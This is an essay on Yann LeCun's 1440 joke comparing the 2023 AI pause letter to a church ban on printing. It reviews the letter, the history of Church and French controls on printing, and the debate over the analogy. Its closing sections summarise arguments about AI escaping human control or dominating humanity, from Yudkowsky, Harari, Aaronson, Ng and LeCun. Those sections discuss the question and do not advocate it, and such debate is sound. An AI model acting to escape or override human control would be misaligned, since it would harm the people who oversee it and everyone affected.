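# Yann LeCun's "The year is 1440" post comparing the AI pause letter to a ban on the printing press

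## What did LeCun post, and what was he answering?

In spring 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted a joke on Twitter in which the Catholic Church of 1440 called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. He was answering an open letter from March 2023, in which researchers, executives and public figures asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. LeCun was comparing the letter's supporters to clergy afraid of books, and he has used versions of the comparison ever since.

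### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The letter became public on Tuesday 28 March, earlier than the institute had intended, because copies of the embargoed text had appeared on social media.

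The letter's signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, so a pause would keep companies from making anything stronger than GPT-4, but people could still use GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

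The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI. Independent auditors would check that developers followed the protocols, which were meant to ensure that systems meeting them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. They wrote that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

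On 31 March the Future of Life Institute tried to clarify its request in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that it did not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market, and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". It also explained that "more powerful than GPT-4" could be judged by the total computation in a training run, which most researchers accept as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

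In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. Those four could have kept collecting data, refining GPT-4 and connecting it to other software throughout the pause. Mowshowitz supported the letter but expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He valued it as practice, because rival companies would learn that they could reach an agreement before they had to reach a harder one.

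Some of the letter's reasons for a pause concerned familiar social harms, such as propaganda flooding information channels or machines taking over even fulfilling jobs. Others concerned the possibility that "nonhuman minds" might outnumber and replace people, and that humanity might lose control of its civilization. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had deliberately combined the two sets of worries, since a pause in training was the only step readily available against either, and he regretted that they had. LeCun's joke fits the first set better, because a printing press can spread lies and put copyists out of work, but it has no aims of its own.

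The drafters had cited historical precedents before LeCun compared the pause to a ban on the printing press. They wrote that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and in a note they listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (edits that pass to later generations), gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and eugenics. In its answers of 31 March, the institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after voluntarily halting some of that work.

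Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with, among others, Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building large models. The physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who each won a Nobel Prize the following year, also signed. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March. By 5 May there were 27,565, and the letter's page now lists 31,810. Nobody from OpenAI was among the early signatories.

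### LeCun's first answer

LeCun was an obvious person to ask about the pause. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He and Bengio now disagreed about the pause. LeCun also worked for Meta, which was training its own large language models, but he still objected to the pause after he left Meta and founded a start-up, AMI Labs, in 2025. When Angelo (2026) interviewed him for Fortune, he still held that AI was another set of tools, not fundamentally different from those of earlier technological revolutions.

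LeCun first reacted to the letter on Twitter, writing, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." Yao (2023) quoted the post on 30 March in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* and added that LeCun had later deleted it.

LeCun probably denied signing the letter because somebody had signed it in his name. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that the early list included people impersonating LeCun, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute removed the false names and stopped displaying new signatures until it had verified them. LeCun may therefore have been correcting the record as much as joining a debate, and his short post gave no argument beyond the word "premise".

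Many other people objected to the letter that week, for very different reasons. Emily Bender, a linguist whose work the drafters had cited, called the letter "dripping" with hype and wrote that they had misused her research, which dealt with harms from existing language models and from the concentration of power in the hands of people. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that research, found it ironic that the signatories wanted to halt models stronger than GPT-4 while ignoring the problems with GPT-4. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. LeCun, by contrast, rejected the idea that building stronger models was dangerous enough to justify a halt. He soon made that case at length alongside the AI researcher Andrew Ng in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

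### The joke and how it works

LeCun's post is a three-sentence mock news bulletin set in 1440, in which the Catholic Church has called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press and movable type. The speaker warns that if commoners got hold of books, they could read the Bible for themselves and society would end.

Movable type consists of reusable metal letters, cast individually, that a printer sets into a page and later takes apart for the next one. UCLA's course text *The Invention and Spread of Printing* describes how people pressed images from carved wood blocks onto cloth, and stamped metal into wax and leather, long before anyone in Europe made movable type work, in the German city of Mainz. Movable type made books much cheaper because the same letters could print any page, while a carved block could print only one. The moratorium in LeCun's post is fictional, and 1440 is a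 customary round date for Johannes Gutenberg's early work on the technique, though a slightly early one, since his Bible appeared around 1455.

The post does not mention AI, but in the last days of March 2023 anyone who followed AI news would have connected "six months" with the pause letter. The word "moratorium" was another clue. The letter uses it only for what governments should do if the laboratories failed to agree, but Fortune had called the whole request a "six-month moratorium" and described it as a halt to the development of advanced AI, which is broader than a halt to training runs above a threshold.

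In the analogy, the Church stands for the institute and the signatories, learned and well-placed people who say they are protecting the public. The press stands for AI, especially language models such as GPT-4, and the commoners are ordinary users. The Bible stands for knowledge that people had received through an authority and could now consult directly. The post's closing fear for society parodies the letter's question about losing control of civilization.

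The humour depends on hindsight. Nearly every modern reader is glad that ordinary people learned to read and own books, so the alarm in the post sounds foolish. It also sounds self-interested, because priests have something to lose when laypeople read scripture without them. LeCun invites the reader to hear the pause letter in the same way, but he offers no evidence that its signatories acted out of self-interest.

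The signatories also warned about unaccountable power, but in their account the tech companies held it, as the Church does in LeCun's. They wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". At a press conference that week, Bengio spoke of a dangerous concentration of power, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, warned of losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". Each side accused the other of denying the public something, which for LeCun was access to a useful technology and for the signatories was a say in whether companies should build it.

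The joke also differs from the letter because LeCun's Church wants to stop people from using a machine that already exists, whereas the signatories would have let every existing system keep running.

### Earlier jokes, and how far this one travelled

The 1440 post combines two things LeCun had said a few months earlier. In November 2022 he joked on Twitter about a worrying new craze called "writing", treating an old and harmless-looking technology as if it had just arrived and frightened everybody. In December 2022 he accused a French research group of medieval obscurantism, meaning that it was deliberately keeping knowledge from people. The 1440 post has the same form as the joke. Its medieval setting and its charge that somebody is keeping knowledge from the public come from the December accusation.

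Other people brought up the printing press at about the same time. Mowshowitz's collection of reactions included a set of questions from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked whether the case for the pause would have applied equally to "the printing press, radio, airplanes, the Internet". Aaronson was raising the same point as LeCun, without mentioning the Church. Mowshowitz answered with a firm no where the danger was human extinction, but conceded that for some of the letter's other worries the answer was "kind of, yeah".

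No dated count of the 1440 post's likes, views or reposts has turned up, so there is no figure to support calling it viral. No translation has turned up either, and the exact day of posting is uncertain. Early coverage is little help. Yao's article, which presented LeCun as the letter's notable dissenter, quoted the post he deleted, and Vice mentioned him only as a victim of impersonation.

There is better evidence that LeCun made the comparison habitually. *Artifical Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans*, a 2024 essay that reviews his posts and interviews, notes that in 2023 he "first referred to the Catholic Church attempting to ban printing" and then moved on to the Ottoman Empire. The essay identifies the Ottoman version in several posts and at least two interviews, and treats it as his main argument. He did not drop the Church for good, however. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*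 describes him on stage at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, citing the Church and the Ottomans together as powers that had tried to resist the press and failed.

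## Did the Catholic Church try to stop the printing press?

There is no record of a pope or church council asking for a halt to printing, in 1440 or later. Church officials were among the press's first customers, and several praised it as a gift from God. In the late 1470s they began to control it, mostly by requiring printers to get approval for each book. King Francis I of France came closest to the moratorium in LeCun's post when he banned printing in January 1535, but he suspended the ban six weeks later.

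### What existed in 1440

The 1440 date in LeCun's post goes back to fifteenth-century printers. In 1483 Erhard Ratdolt published the *Chronicon*, a world chronicle by the early Christian historian Eusebius, in Venice. His editor added an entry under 1440 that credited Gutenberg with an ingenious way of printing books. The online reference History of Information quotes the bibliographer Paul Needham, who thinks this entry influenced the Cologne Chronicle of 1499. The Cologne chronicler wrote that the technique began to be developed in 1440 and that actual printing began in 1450. The earlier date persisted. Schacter (2023) mentions in *Jewish Technophobia* that David Ganz, a Jewish chronicler who died in 1613, put his own praise of printing under 1440.

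Gutenberg was living in Strasbourg in 1440. A year earlier he had been a defendant in a lawsuit over a partnership to make mirrors for pilgrims, who hoped to use them to catch the holy light of the relics at Aachen. Witnesses also mentioned a press with "four pieces" lying in it, which Gutenberg wanted separated so that nobody could tell what they were for. *Gutenberg and his time in data*, a timeline of his life, treats it as highly probable that these were parts of his first printing experiments.

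Needham is more cautious. He accepts the scholar Kurt Köster's argument that all the disputed words in the testimony could describe mirror-making equally well, and he points out that the earliest surviving typography is all connected with Mainz and none of it with Strasbourg. He does not rule out that Gutenberg was experimenting with type in 1440. But even if Gutenberg was, his partners had to keep the work secret, so no bishop could have known about it and banned it.

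Gutenberg was back in Mainz by 1448. In 1450 he began borrowing from Johann Fust, a Mainz lawyer, who put a total of 1,600 guilders into the business. The workshop printed its Latin Bible between about 1452 and 1454, and someone was offering unbound sections of it for sale in Frankfurt in the autumn of 1454. Finished copies probably reached most buyers around 1455, fifteen years after the date in LeCun's joke.

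### The Church as a customer

The earliest precise date in European typography comes from an indulgence, a Church certificate remitting punishment for sins. Pope Nicholas V granted this indulgence to people who gave money for the defence of Cyprus against the Turks. The printed form had blank spaces for the buyer's name, the place and the date. History of Information's *The 31-Line Indulgence Provides the Earliest Precise Date for European Typography* describes a copy that Margaretha Kremer and her son Johann received in Erfurt on 22 October 1454. Erfurt is several hundred kilometres from Mainz, so the printer must have finished the form at least some days earlier.

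Forty-six copies of this edition survive, although the offer expired at the end of April 1455. Indulgences suited printing because the Church needed many copies of the same short text, and a scribe had to fill in only a few words on each. Two years later a printer produced a papal bull, a formal decree of the pope, in Latin and German. Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz* links the Latin edition to a mandate from the archbishop of Mainz, who allowed the bull to be proclaimed in his archdiocese in October 1456.

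Aeneas Silvius Piccolomini, then bishop of Siena and later Pope Pius II, saw several quires (the folded gatherings that make up a book) of Gutenberg's Bible in Frankfurt and was impressed. He described them in a letter to the Spanish cardinal Juan de Carvajal on 12 March 1455. Gandy (2025), who catalogues early printed books at the John Rylands Library in Manchester, gives a translation. Piccolomini found the lettering clean and free of errors, told Carvajal that he could read it "effortlessly, even without glasses", and expressed no worry about who might read the Bibles. Witnesses had told him that 158 copies were complete, or perhaps 180.

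Printing reached Italy through a monastery. Around 1464, two German printers, Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, set up a press in the Benedictine monastery of Santa Scolastica at Subiaco, about 30 miles east of Rome, according to the John Rylands Library (2023). In 1465 they printed the works of Lactantius, a fourth-century Christian writer. Cambridge University Library's *Lactantius (c. 240–c. 320) Opera (1465)* identifies this as the first dated book printed in Italy, and names clerics and humanist scholars as the press's intended readers. A scholar quoted by History of Information thinks people close to Pope Paul II almost certainly arranged the printers' move to Italy.

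Giovanni Andrea Bussi, the bishop of Aléria in Corsica, said nearly the opposite of what LeCun's imaginary clergyman says. According to History of Information, he told Paul II in 1468 that God had given Christendom a gift "which enables even the pauper to acquire books", and that prices had fallen by 80 percent. Bussi was chief editor for Sweynheym and Pannartz, who had by then moved to Rome, so he was also promoting their books. His figure is probably too high as a general estimate. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, puts printed books in Italy around 1470 at about half the price of handwritten ones, though he also cites a 1467 case in which the printed copy cost a fifth as much.

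German bishops also liked the press because it let them give every priest the same words to say. Handwritten service books differed from parish to parish. In 1479 Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, brought in three printers to produce a corrected breviary, the book of daily prayers for the clergy. Kawohl argues that uniformity mattered more to Rudolf than cost. People were not yet used to identical copies. When the cathedral at Regensburg had a missal printed in 1485, its clergy proofread the copies one by one and concluded that it was like a divine miracle that they all agreed.

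Bern University Library's *Media change* gives a different account: the Church was at first reticent about printing because it feared heresy and the effect of printing on uneducated laypeople. But the only decree in support of this dates from 1485, thirty years after the Mainz Bible. The Church did have these fears by then, but there is little sign of them in what bishops and popes did with the press in its first two decades.

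### Two critics of the press

Some individual clergymen did object to printing. Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe in Venice, appealed to the doge, the city's elected ruler, in the early 1470s. He complained that printers were taking work from scribes, selling cheap books full of mistakes, and corrupting young people with erotic Latin poetry. The appeal failed, and by the end of the century Venice was the largest centre of printing in Europe.

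Johannes Trithemius, the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim in western Germany, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492. He worried that monks would stop copying books by hand, which he valued as a spiritual exercise and a cure for idleness. He also doubted that printed books would last, writing that parchment could survive for a thousand years but paper perhaps only two hundred. He did not call for a ban on printing, and he had this book printed in Mainz in 1494.

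Neither man's main complaint was that commoners would read the Bible. De Strata is closer to LeCun's clergyman because he wanted the authorities to act and had a livelihood to protect, but he spoke for scribes and appealed to a secular ruler.

### How licensing developed

Under pre-publication licensing, a printer may print a text only after an authority has examined and approved it. The first known proposal for it was a response to bad editing. In 1470 the humanist bishop Niccolò Perotti, annoyed by errors in a new edition of the Roman author Pliny, suggested that Pope Paul II appoint somebody to check classical texts before they went to press, but nothing came of it.

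In March 1479, Pope Sixtus IV sent a brief, a short papal letter, authorising the University of Cologne to use Church penalties against people who printed, bought or read heretical books. The brief did not restrict the trade in other books.

The archbishop of Mainz, Berthold of Henneberg, went further on 22 March 1485. He forbade anyone in his archdiocese to translate works on any subject into German, or to sell such translations, unless scholars from the universities of Mainz or Erfurt had approved them. New books needed approval before printing, and books already in print needed it before sale. Offenders faced excommunication (exclusion from the sacraments), confiscation of the books and fines.

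Berthold's reasons are the closest match to LeCun's joke. He called printing a divine art, but complained that people were abusing it for vanity or money by giving sacred texts to the common people. He thought German was too poor a language to convey the meaning of the Greek and Latin, and he asked how "ignorant and unlearned men and women" could find the true meaning of scripture. Kawohl compares his claim to a kind of copyright, reading it as a claim to speak for the Bible's authors and so to decide who could publish them in German.

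He needed help to enforce the edict. He sent a copy to Frankfurt with a letter telling the city council to have one or two scholars examine all the books on sale at the fair. Rudolf of Scherenberg, the bishop with the new breviary, had the edict printed in Würzburg and ordered priests to read it from the pulpit.

In November 1487, Innocent VIII made approval a general rule with a bull against the printers of condemned books. History of Information describes it as the first papal bull concerned with printing. Printers in Rome had to submit their texts to the master of the sacred palace, the pope's theologian, and printers elsewhere had to submit theirs to the local bishop or his deputy.

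Leo X repeated and tightened the rule in *Inter sollicitudines*, which the Fifth Lateran Council, a general council of the Church, approved on 4 May 1515. The text, *On printing books*, begins by praising printing. Leo wrote that it had come about with God's assistance and had brought many benefits, since people could now buy many books cheaply. He then described complaints that some books contained errors of faith and others attacked the reputations of "prominent persons of rank". He wanted supervision to prevent the misuse of a beneficial discovery.

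The decree covered every book or other writing, in Rome and in all other dioceses. In Rome the pope's vicar and the master of the sacred palace had to examine the text. Elsewhere the bishop, or a delegate who knew about books, had to examine it with the local inquisitor, who investigated heresy. The examiners had to sign a warrant in their own hand. A printer who went ahead without a warrant would have his books burned in public, pay a hundred ducats towards the building of St Peter's in Rome, lose the right to print for a year and be excommunicated. If he kept defying the Church, his bishop could punish him further.

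Leo's rule also required the examiners to issue their approval "freely and without delay", and they too risked excommunication if they disobeyed. He evidently expected presses to keep running while the checks took place. His own decree was also printed. The Morgan Library's *Bulla super impressione librorum*, a catalogue record of the first edition, notes that somebody corrected a mistake on the opening page with a pasted slip of paper.

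A moratorium stops a whole activity for a time, regardless of what any particular product contains, while licensing lets the activity continue but has an authority judge each product, usually with no end date. The only halt to printing in Leo's decree was a one-year suspension for printers who broke the rules. His system is more like the pause letter's proposal for independent auditors than its proposal for a six-month pause.

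The Reformation began two years after the decree and made control of books more urgent for Rome. In 1559 Paul IV issued the first Roman Index, a list of authors and books that Catholics could not print, own or read. It could ban books already in print, so it covered works that licensing had missed, including those from Protestant cities, where no Catholic bishop could examine books before printing. Pius IV's revised version of 1564 kept Leo's licensing rule and added detailed rules for readers, including one about the Bible.

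### Could commoners already read the Bible?

The first printed Bible would not have helped many commoners. It was in Latin, which few of them could read, and a copy cost about 30 florins, roughly three years' wages for a clerk. Printers across Europe issued ninety-four editions of the Latin Bible in the fifteenth century, mainly for churches, monasteries and scholars.

Bibles in the languages people spoke at home still followed quickly. Johannes Mentelin printed the first German Bible in Strasbourg in 1466. An Italian Bible, translated by the monk Niccolò Malermi, came out in Venice in 1471. By the time Martin Luther published his German New Testament in September 1522, printers had produced eighteen editions of the complete Bible in High or Low German. At least ten Italian editions had appeared by 1500.

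Berthold's edict did not stop this trade even in the area under his authority, which included the diocese of Augsburg. Printers there published four more German Bibles between 1487 and 1518, though censors may have approved some of them.

Attitudes also varied from country to country. In 1409, the English bishops banned new English translations of scripture made without Church approval. They were reacting to the followers of John Wycliffe, a theologian whose supporters had translated the Bible and attacked the clergy. LeCun's joke is accurate in that some churchmen in 1440 feared what laypeople would do with a Bible they could read, but they were worried about translation, and England had no printing press yet.

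The fear became a rule for the whole Catholic Church a century later. The Roman Index of 1559 prohibited vernacular Bibles unless the Inquisition gave permission. The fourth rule of the 1564 Index was slightly milder and allowed a layperson to read a Catholic translation with written permission from the bishop or inquisitor, who was to consult the person's priest or confessor first. The stated reason was that people's rashness would make vernacular Bibles do more harm than good if everyone could have them. Anyone who read or owned one without permission could not be absolved of sins in confession until he had handed it over. A bookseller who supplied one to someone without permission forfeited the price.

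This was much stricter than anything Gutenberg's contemporaries had faced. It also targeted readers and booksellers. A printer in Rome or Venice could still print prayer books, law books and Latin classics as long as he had his licences.

### The French ban of 1535

France had at first been generous to its printers. According to Books On Books' *Bookmark — Anniversary of the Book’s Freedom from Taxation*, Louis XII reduced their taxes in 1513 and wrote that the invention of printing "seems rather divine than human". His successor, Francis I, liked to appear as a patron of scholars. The theologians of the University of Paris, known as the Sorbonne, were less friendly to the new learning. According to Bridwell Library's *Censorship at the University of Paris*, they took on censoring texts for the kingdom but relied on the crown and the parlement, the high court in Paris, to enforce their decisions.

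The story of the ban appears in *Melanchthon's Attempt at Conciliation, and the Year of the Placards*, a chapter by the nineteenth-century historian Henry Baird. On 7 June 1533 the Sorbonne theologians petitioned Francis to suppress printing forever, because it was multiplying heretical books. He did not act on the petition for a year and a half. Then, on the morning of 18 October 1534, Parisians found posters attacking the Catholic mass on walls all over the city. Somebody had also fixed one to the door of the king's bedchamber in his castle at Amboise.

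On 13 January 1535 Francis sent the parlement an edict forbidding anyone in France to print any book, on pain of hanging. Royal edicts usually took force once the parlement registered them, but it declined to register this one. On 23 February Francis suspended the ban until he decided otherwise. He asked the parlement for twenty-four names, from which he would choose twelve. Those twelve alone would be allowed to print, in Paris only, books that the authorities had approved and thought necessary. Nobody was to print anything until he had chosen them.

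For a few weeks, a Catholic ruler did try to stop every press in his kingdom. The second order comes close to a moratorium in form, since the presses were to stand idle while the authorities arranged a system of control. It is unclear how many printers stopped. The text of the first edict is lost, and we know its main provision only because Francis repeated it in the second. Printing continued in France. The brothers Melchior and Gaspar Trechsel, for example, published an illustrated *Dance of Death* in Lyon in 1538.

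Anger at the posters explains the timing of the ban better than the Sorbonne's petition, which had gone unanswered for more than a year before the posters appeared. Baird blames the Sorbonne, but he wrote with open sympathy for the Protestants. Still, the petition shows that the Church played a larger part than the king's signature suggests. The theologians asked for a permanent ban on printing, which the Church in LeCun's post did not.

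Francis's son Henri II settled for licensing. Rideau's *Commentary on the French Censorship Act of 1547* describes the edicts of 1547 and 1551 as the start of a systematic requirement for permission before publication, and the crown tightly controlled the book trade until 1789. The Roman Index lasted until 1966. If LeCun had set his joke in Mainz in 1485 or Paris in 1533, he could have referred to real churchmen who were alarmed by what people could now read in print. He would still have had to invent the six-month limit, because the controls that the Church and the French crown managed to keep in place had no end date.

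## Is the printing press a fair comparison for AI?

The printing press is a reasonable comparison for the social harms in the pause letter, such as propaganda and lost jobs. It is a weak one for the fear that people could lose control of AI systems. LeCun's post contains no explicit argument, but a reader who finds it persuasive as well as funny is accepting something like this:

1. People in authority feared the printing press.
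2. Their fear protected their own control of knowledge.
3. Printing did far more good than harm.
4. AI resembles printing in the ways that matter.
5. A pause in AI would therefore be a mistake.

LeCun explained much of the reasoning behind the post on 7 April 2023, in an online discussion of the letter with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. LeCun said that he was all for regulating products but saw no point in regulating research, and he cited the printing press as an example. He said the Catholic Church had resisted the press because it believed printing would destroy society, and added, "And it did." By his account, people read the Bible, Protestantism followed, and Europe had religious wars for a couple of hundred years. But printing also spread science, rationalism and democracy, so LeCun judged its overall effect good. He expected AI to amplify human intelligence in the same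 way and perhaps to bring a new Enlightenment.

### Fear and self-interest

LeCun's account of the Church is too simple. Bishops were among the first to welcome the press, and Rome began to control books only decades later. But by 1485 the archbishop of Mainz feared how ordinary people would interpret scripture, so the claim that authorities feared printing is roughly true for a later date than 1440.

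An objection can be right even when the person making it has something to lose. The Venetian friar Filippo de Strata wanted to protect the income of scribes, but he also complained that printed books were full of mistakes. Niccolò Perotti, a bishop who had no such income to defend, made the same complaint.

LeCun again raised the subject of motives in a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024), where he asked whom a ban on AI would protect and wondered whether some people wanted regulation in order to keep their jobs. That motive does not fit Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientist among the signatories. When an audience member asked in April 2023 why Bengio had signed, LeCun attributed it to his old friend's political beliefs, saying that Bengio thought it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit. The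 charge of self-interest fits Elon Musk better, because he incorporated his own AI company in the month of the letter. But LeCun's employer, Meta, also stood to lose from a pause. Any objection based on motives therefore applies to both sides, and it does not settle whether training stronger models is dangerous.

### What printing did to Europe

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), measured how printing affected city growth by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand. Between 1500 and 1600, their populations grew by about 21 percentage points more than the others', while the average city grew by 30 percent.

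Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from there, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press whatever their prospects. He again found that cities with presses grew faster. Population is a rough measure of benefit, and some of the growth may have come at the expense of neighbouring towns. Even so, this is good evidence that, within a few generations, printing helped the places that adopted it.

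In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin used the same distance to study religion. He estimated that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. This supports LeCun's claim that presses helped create the Protestant movement. It does not show how much printing contributed to the later fighting, since rulers also fought over land and succession. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 alone killed several million people.

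LeCun acknowledged to Fridman that the press had created 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but said he did not think anyone today would call its overall effect negative. The concession weakens his joke a little, because the clergyman in the 1440 post predicts that society will end, and by LeCun's own account the prediction was partly right. It sounds silly now because modern readers have the benefits of printing and did not live through the wars.

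The economist Tyler Cowen had already made the same argument in earnest in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on 27 March, the day before the pause letter became public. He counted the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler among printing's effects, but still thought that anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat". But his case for AI rested mainly on the difficulty of prediction. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change, so nobody can know what AI will do, and each specific story of disaster is unlikely. He also thought that a long period of stability was ending anyway, and that a society that rejected AI would get the upheaval without the rewards.

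Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to go from having no idea what will happen to expecting that things will be fine. He had seen people with no idea when powerful AI would arrive take that as a reason to expect it late, then be surprised by how fast the field moved. Cowen's argument from history has the same weakness. If nobody in 1450 could foresee the effects of printing, then those who welcomed it were lucky, and their luck is little evidence of how the next invention will turn out.

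### Choosing the example

Printing is also a hand-picked case. Citing only the feared technologies that turned out well can make any fear look foolish. Leaded petrol is a case where the fear was justified. In 1925 American doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. The manufacturer stopped selling it for about a year while a government committee investigated, then resumed sales when the committee found no grounds for a ban. Countries spent the last decades of the century removing lead from petrol because it had damaged children's brains.

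Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* raised a similar objection after LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023. It argued that LeCun was asking the public to trust him about safety, though many experts had been certain their inventions were safe until those inventions killed people.

A fair sample would include every technology that people feared at the time, whether or not the fear proved right. That includes technologies that society stopped, which are easy to overlook because nobody can check what effects they would have had. The pause letter cites some of these as precedents, such as human cloning. Its list is also biased, because most readers already approve of restraint in those cases. But it does show that scientists and governments have held back some technologies without causing their societies to decline, which a reader of the 1440 post might not expect.

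Ng disputed the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, a precedent that supporters of the pause often cited. He agreed that the conference's containment rules had been a good idea. Researchers were working with monkey viruses, and a new disease could have escaped and infected people. He saw no comparable way for AI to escape. He added that governments can make companies shut down their servers but cannot switch off a pathogen after its release. Shutting down servers would stop a model like GPT-4, which ran only on machines that OpenAI and its partners controlled, but not an open-weight model, because anyone may have a copy.

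### Scott Aaronson's question

Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked the pause letter's signatories whether their reasons would have applied to almost any new technology, beginning with the printing press. The reasoning he had in mind was that nobody knows the implications yet, terrible people will probably misuse the technology, and so everyone should wait until they are confident that this will not happen. Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, but said he was speaking only for himself.

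Aaronson thought the question was easy for people who share Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, whom he called the "Orthodox". He said they would reply that AI differs from every earlier technology because it "could become to us as we are to orangutans". Orangutans survive only where people let them, and no printing press could put people in that position. Aaronson considered the Orthodox view consistent but did not share it. He could not fill in the steps between training GPT-5 and the death of everyone on Earth, and he found it just as easy to imagine GPT-5 saving the world.

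He was harder on signatories who played down GPT's abilities and dismissed talk of catastrophe. To be consistent, he wrote, they should say openly that Europe ought to have paused improvements to printing presses to avert its religious wars, and paused radio transmitters to prevent Hitler's rise. They should also say that they would have trusted their governments to foresee the harms and manage the pauses. This version of LeCun's argument leaves out the Church, and it is better because it tests the signatories' reasons without questioning their motives.

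One of the letter's demands would also have blocked the printing press. The letter said developers should hold back any powerful AI system until they had good reason to believe that it would do good and that they could manage its risks. Nobody could have had such confidence in printing in 1450. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, admitted that no new technology with wide social effects could ever meet this standard. He would have asked only for certainty that a new system can be contained and does not threaten humanity's existence. The printing press would easily have met that narrower standard, so a signatory who adopts it can defend a pause on AI without defending one on printing.

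### Machines that act

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what kind of thing an AI model is. The closest scholarly support for LeCun comes from Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that a large model condenses an enormous amount of human writing and lets people draw on what others have already worked out, as writing, print and libraries did, and that it is misleading to think of it mainly as an intelligent agent. French Tech Journal reports that LeCun has also described language models as the same kind of technology as the printing press.

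This view is compatible with a pause. Societies had to build new norms and institutions around print, and on this view they will have to do the same for AI. A supporter of the letter could accept all of this and ask for time to do that work.

Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the pause letter, disputed the comparison in a video conversation with LeCun for the French magazine Le Point, published as *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023). When LeCun said that people could use any tool for good or ill, such as a knife to cook or to kill, Harari answered that a knife cannot decide which to do. LeCun then said that printing had destroyed European society in the sixteenth century but had also brought the Enlightenment. Harari agreed but said the press "wasn't powerful enough" to destroy humanity, and he did not think humanity would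 survive another round of religious wars fought with AI and nuclear bombs. He added that AI, unlike a printing press, can write books.

Harari made the same distinction elsewhere that year. CNE.news quotes him as saying in Portugal that Gutenberg's press printed as many Bibles as people ordered it to, whereas AI can create its own ideas. In September, according to Fortune (2023), he told a London audience that AI was unlike any earlier invention, including nuclear weapons and the press.

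Few direct replies to the 1440 post can still be found. None have turned up from Tegmark, Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell or Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also signed the letter, although all four have publicly disagreed with LeCun about AI. Harari responded to the same comparison just after LeCun made it aloud, and he may never have seen the post.

Yudkowsky's argument with LeCun on Twitter in late April 2023 was about control, not printing. LeCun cited corporations as very capable entities that people control through law. The researcher Daniel Eth objected that one of the first large corporations, the East India Company, had raised armies and conquered a good part of the world's population. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations were superhuman in the relevant sense. He wrote that many people with spears can defeat one, but that thinking does not add up that way, since the chess champion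 Garry Kasparov had beaten a huge international team led by four grandmasters. He was not even sure that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. If he was right, people can learn little from corporations about governing a machine that thinks better than any person.

In his exchanges with Yudkowsky and Tegmark that month, LeCun answered that machines would have no wish to take over. He called the idea that intelligent systems would inevitably dominate or destroy humanity "preposterous", because somebody would have to design them to do it. He had told Ng's audience that the drive to dominate exists in humans and some other social species but not in solitary ones. He wrote that if engineers could not make advanced systems safe, the worst outcome was that nobody would deploy them. He also thought the debate was premature. He said nobody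 can design seat belts for a car that does not exist, and he believed human-level machines were still far off.

LeCun was relying on people to notice danger in time and stop. He told Ng's audience that cars and aircraft had become safe through corrections after real harm, and a society that prints a harmful book can likewise recover and pass a law. This method works only if the early failures are small and visible, and Harari thought that some mistakes might leave nobody to learn from them.

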